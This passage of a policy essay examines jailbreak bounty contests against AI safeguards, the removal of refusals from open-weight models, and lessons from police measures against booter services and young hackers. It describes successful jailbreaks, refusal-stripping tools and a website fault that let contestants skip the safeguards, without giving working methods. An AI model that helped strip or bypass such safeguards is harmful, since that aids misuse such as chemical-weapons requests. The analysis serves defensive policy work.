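Companies also pay people to attack their safeguards. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* describes filters that check what users send to Claude and what it sends back. To test an early version, Anthropic invited outsiders to look for jailbreaks, ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic claims new AI security method blocks 95% of jailbreaks*, the company listed ten forbidden questions and offered $15,000 for a single technique that got detailed answers to all of them. About 185 people spent some 3,000 hours on it over two months, and nobody succeeded.

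In February 2025 Anthropic opened a second test to the public, with eight levels of questions about chemical weapons. Within six days somebody had passed all eight, though they needed more than one technique. The Decoder reports that participants had by then spent about 3,700 hours and sent 300,000 messages.

Pliny, one of the best-known jailbreakers and the maker of the OBLITERATUS toolkit, wanted Anthropic to publish the data from its contest and refused to compete for a $30,000 bounty. The notes to an interview in Latent Space's *Jailbreaking AGI* also mention faults in the website and the automatic judging, and changes to the goal partway through. VentureBeat confirms that a fault in the website let some people, including Pliny, advance without defeating the safeguards. The other complaints come only from Pliny.

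The demand for data has a reasonable basis. Hundreds of thousands of messages written by the public helped one company improve its product. If other researchers had them, they could check Anthropic's claims and build defences for other models, including open-weight ones whose developers can't afford such a contest. But the successful messages were ways of getting help with chemical weapons, and publishing them all could have helped the people the filters are meant to stop. Anthropic could perhaps have released the failed attempts, or shared the rest with researchers under an agreement. Pliny's own group, BT6, accepts that some selection is sensible, since it vets members for skill and integrity, but it turns down work if it can't publish the data.

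OpenAI offered terms closer to Pliny's in August 2025. It had just released two open-weight models, and it put up $500,000 in prizes for people who found new kinds of flaws in the smaller one. It also promised to publish a test dataset based on the findings it confirmed. Publication is easier to justify for an open-weight model, because anyone who wants to attack it can already download it.

Anthropic's next bounty, by contrast, was by invitation only. Anthropic said in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) that a small group would get quicker feedback, and it invited experienced newcomers to apply. Even so, people who object to companies choosing who may see what are unlikely to join an invitation-only programme. In June 2026 Pliny publicly claimed to have bypassed Claude Fable 5's safeguards soon after its launch. Anthropic disputed this, according to VPNCentral's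 *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*.

Some of the most skilled people seem to care at least as much about a contest's terms as about its prize. Someone who believes in free information may see a well-paid but secret bounty as a request to change sides.

### Why a bounty fits a modified model badly

A bounty is useful because the company fixes the reported flaw and customers install the fix, which makes knowledge of the flaw much less valuable to criminals. If a maker reported that a Qwen model's refusals could be removed, Alibaba could not fix the copies that people had already downloaded. Everybody in the field already knows that refusals can be removed, so the report would teach Alibaba nothing, and no company has a reason to pay for the same information repeatedly.

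The maker gets little from the exchange either. A security researcher's work is done once the company knows about the flaw, but a maker usually wants a working model that does not refuse. Reporting the method wouldn't produce one, and a maker who agreed not to publish would give up the downloads and thanks that may be part of the reward.

A computer crime case shows how little later cooperation can do once something is public. In September 2016, Mirai's author posted its code on a hacking forum. The program took over poorly protected devices and used them for attacks. Collier and colleagues say that the author apparently feared arrest and wanted an excuse for having a copy. Three weeks later, somebody used a network of Mirai devices to attack the internet company Dyn, making Twitter, Netflix and many other sites unavailable. Three men later admitted their part in creating and using Mirai.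 They helped investigators and the security industry, and received probation and community service instead of prison. Their help was valuable, but it could not undo the release. The case also suggests that the threat of arrest can occasionally cause a release.

Two kinds of bounty would fit better. A developer with a defence worth testing could pay people to try to strip a new model's refusals before publishing it. Such a contest could improve defences like the Carnegie Mellon researchers', which still failed against Heretic 18% of the time. Contestants would need the weights, so the developer would have to use a small model that could do little damage if it leaked.

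A developer could also pay for reports of needless refusals. These refusals are ordinary flaws, because the developer can correct them in the next version and reporting them is harmless. Paying for the reports would take makers' most common complaint seriously and test it.

### What the channels could offer

Some of the reasons people give for wanting modified models are requests that a developer could meet in another way.

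| What people want | What could supply it | Who would still go without |
|---|---|---|
| Help with harmless work that models refuse | Narrower rules, and rewards for reporting needless refusals | People who need the answer before the next version |
| A capable model for security testing | Access for users whom the company has checked | Testers who want privacy or can't prove who they are |
| A model without refusals to study | A research copy supplied under an agreement | Independent researchers, if approval depends on an employer |
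| Recognition for technical skill | Contests that name the winners and publish the results | People who want to be known for a model others use |

Approved users can already get some of the most capable models with fewer safeguards. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it reserved Mythos 5, which has the same underlying abilities but fewer safeguards, for approved customers (VPNCentral). A security team with access to Mythos 5 has much less need of a modified model. A self-taught tester who uses a pseudonym would struggle to get approval and might reasonably prefer a weaker model they can use without it.

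Research copies would mainly help people who study closed models, since researchers can usually alter an open-weight one themselves.

No channel for requesting access can satisfy someone who objects to having to ask for it. A permit from one of the big AI companies would only have confirmed Weidmann's complaint about their power, and it would not give Hartford a computer that does what its owner wants. Offering vetted access would still be a useful way to test whether makers who cite security work are sincere, because those who wanted only a tool for that work should stop publishing once they have one.

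A customer who pays Abliteration to write scams for testing a filter probably isn't acting on principle, and might switch to a large developer that allowed the work. Legitimate channels may therefore reduce the number of people who use modified models more than the number who make them.

### Arrests, takedowns and adverts

Police have tested a wider range of measures on "booters", websites that knock other websites or gamers offline for a fee. A month's subscription typically cost $10 to $20 in 2019, and many customers were teenagers. Researchers can count the attacks and see how the number changes after the police act, which is rarely possible in the study of crime.

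Collier and colleagues used decoy computers that recorded attacks around the world. They estimated how many attacks to expect each week from June 2016 to April 2019, given the rising trend and the time of year. They found five periods when the real number fell well below that estimate, each beginning close to a well-known event.

| Event | Date | Attacks compared with expectation | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
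| HackForums, a large hacking forum, closed its booter section | October 2016 | 30% fewer | 13 weeks |
| A British court sentenced a man over vDOS | December 2017 | 24% fewer | 3 weeks |
| Police took down Webstresser, the largest booter | April 2018 | 21% fewer | 3 weeks |
| An American court sentenced a Mirai author, among other events | October 2018 | 40% fewer | 8 weeks |
| The FBI seized 15 web addresses and announced three arrests | December 2018 | 32% fewer | 10 weeks |

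Closing many sites, or the place where customers found them, generally worked for longer than closing one. Punishing individuals had no consistent effect. Other changes in the market at the time may have contributed to the 40% drop, and the sentencing of another British booter operator in April 2017 had no visible effect. Because the researchers looked for drops first and then for events to explain them, some of the matches could be coincidences.

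After the Webstresser takedown, attacks fell in most of the countries studied but rose by 146% in the Netherlands, whose police had led the operation. The researchers presume that booter users were taking revenge. Nobody interviewed the attackers, but this is a better example of Sherman's defiance than most because the attacks hit the country responsible.

The cheapest measure had one of the most striking results. From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google adverts telling people in the UK who searched for booters that booter attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets had been rising throughout 2017, at about 60% of the American rate on the study's scale. During the campaign they stopped rising, while attacks on American targets rose faster than before. British attacks began to climb again a few months after the adverts ended.

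*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) reports that the campaign cost only a few thousand pounds and that similar adverts elsewhere in Europe had mixed, short-lived results. Britain was not selected at random, so something else may have held its numbers down. But the pattern makes sense, because Collier and colleagues found that booter users commonly told one another that the attacks did little harm and were more or less legal. The adverts contradicted this just as newcomers were looking for a site, and they seem to have put off new customers more than they changed existing ones.

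Vu and colleagues then studied a much larger operation, in which police seized the web addresses of 48 booters in December 2022 and another 13 addresses the following May. The National Crime Agency also set up fake booters that warned anyone who registered. Attacks fell by 20–40% after the first round of seizures, for about six weeks at most, and part of the drop may have been the usual Christmas dip. The second round made almost no difference.

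Of the 48 booters in the first round, 23 never came back, and one operator started advertising for freelance programming work. The sites that returned under new addresses lost 80–90% of their visitors. The number of attacks still recovered, perhaps because customers found new sites. The change in opinion may last longer, since members of HackForums were much less likely than five years earlier to think that booters were legal or that the police would ignore them.

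The adverts worked by correcting booter customers' false belief that the attacks were legal. Most makers of modified models who think their work is legal are right, so an advert that told them otherwise would be untrue, and they would soon find that out. A truthful advert could say that fraud is a crime whatever software a person uses, but fraudsters already know that. The same method might work on beliefs that are common and false, such as the idea that a modified model never gives anyone more information than a web search would.

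### Cyber Choices and Hack_Right

Police in Britain and the Netherlands also talk to young offenders directly. The British programme, Cyber Choices, explains the law on computer misuse and points people towards legal training and careers. The National Crime Agency coordinates the programme, and regional and local police teams deliver it, according to the agency's *Cyber Choices* page.

The National Crime Agency's *Cyber Prevent* (2026) followed 1,041 people whom police had referred since December 2017, most of them under 18. By September 2025, the authorities could prove that six of them (0.58%) had later committed a computer offence and that 144 (13.8%) had later committed a crime of any kind. The agency compares these rates with benchmarks of 1.14% for computer offences and about 29% for all crime, and concludes that participants reoffended at around half the usual rate or less.

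Neither benchmark is a fair comparison. The 1.14% comes from a survey in which ordinary teenagers admitted to persistent computer offending, so it includes offences unknown to the police, while the agency's own figure counts only offences on police records. With just six cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 1.3%, which includes the benchmark. The 29% comes from people whom the justice system had already dealt with for an offence. Cyber Choices also takes people who are only at risk of committing one, according to its leaflet for parents, *Know their digital world* (2026). A group that includes people who have never offended should offend less whether or not the programme helps.

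The agency acknowledges most of these problems and says it makes no claim about cause, but it also writes that the programme's success is "likely higher" than the figures suggest. The evaluation does show that very few of these people were later proven to have committed a computer offence, which is a good reason not to prosecute them all. In the trials with juveniles, simply letting young people go made little difference to reoffending, so the low figure may be due more to the people than to the programme. A comparison with similar people who received a different intervention would be more informative. Bada, Hutchings and colleagues (2023), in *An evaluation of police interventions for cybercrime prevention*, used this design when they surveyed people who had attended the agency's workshops and others who had received police visits or warning letters.

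The Dutch programme, Hack_Right, is for young people who have committed a first computer offence. It can replace part or all of the ordinary criminal process, but entry is strict. Participants learn about ethical hacking at an organisation, often a security company. Computer Weekly describes the sort of case that led to the programme. Police traced a break-in at a large service provider, which could have cut off much of the country's telephone and internet traffic, to a youngster who had wanted to watch free films. Prosecutors did not know what to do with such people.

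*Hack_Right*, from The Hague University of Applied Sciences, describes an evaluation based on 28 interviews with people who designed the programme, ran it, referred participants to it or took part in it. By then the Dutch authorities had completed 14 pilots. Interviews can show whether a programme makes sense and runs as planned, but not whether it prevents crime, and 14 pilots would be too few to show that. *An alternative intervention for juvenile hackers?* notes that no programme had yet been shown to prevent reoffending among people like the participants.

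Dutch police have since developed a one-day event for people aged 12 to 25 who are interested in computers and sometimes test or cross legal limits (THUAS's *Keeping Young ICT Talent on the Right Path*). Of these programmes' audiences, this one probably has the most in common with hobbyists who alter AI models.

### Makers are not young offenders

If these programmes work, most of the reasons don't apply to makers. Hack_Right can offer an alternative to prosecution because the prosecutor has a case, and Cyber Choices can teach a 15-year-old something new about the law. A maker who has broken no law has no prosecution to avoid, and may already know the licence terms better than the police officer does.

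Makers like Hartford, a former Microsoft engineer, may not need the career advice either. Makers already practise a marketable skill in public, on a site that employers use. But nobody knows how old most of them are or what jobs they have, and some may be teenagers who would welcome a mentor.

Police contact could also do harm. The Cyber Choices leaflet gives "Cheating/Modding online games" as an example of computer crime, next to hacking. Some cheating software breaks the law, but many people modify games with the publisher's permission. A young person who knows this may stop believing the rest of the leaflet. If police added safeguard removal to such a list, they would be treating a mostly legal hobby as an offence, which is how Becker thought deviance began.

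The programmes are based on the idea that some people break rules because they enjoy difficult technical problems, so they offer these people other problems to solve. The National Crime Agency suspects that this suits people who are curious better than people who want money, and thinks it may need a different programme for the second group. An AI developer could make a similar offer without involving the police. It could ask people who had modified its model to help write narrower refusals, pay them for the work and credit them by whatever name they use.

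The developer could easily test whether this changed anything by inviting a random half of those makers to take part, then comparing how many modified models each half published over the following year.
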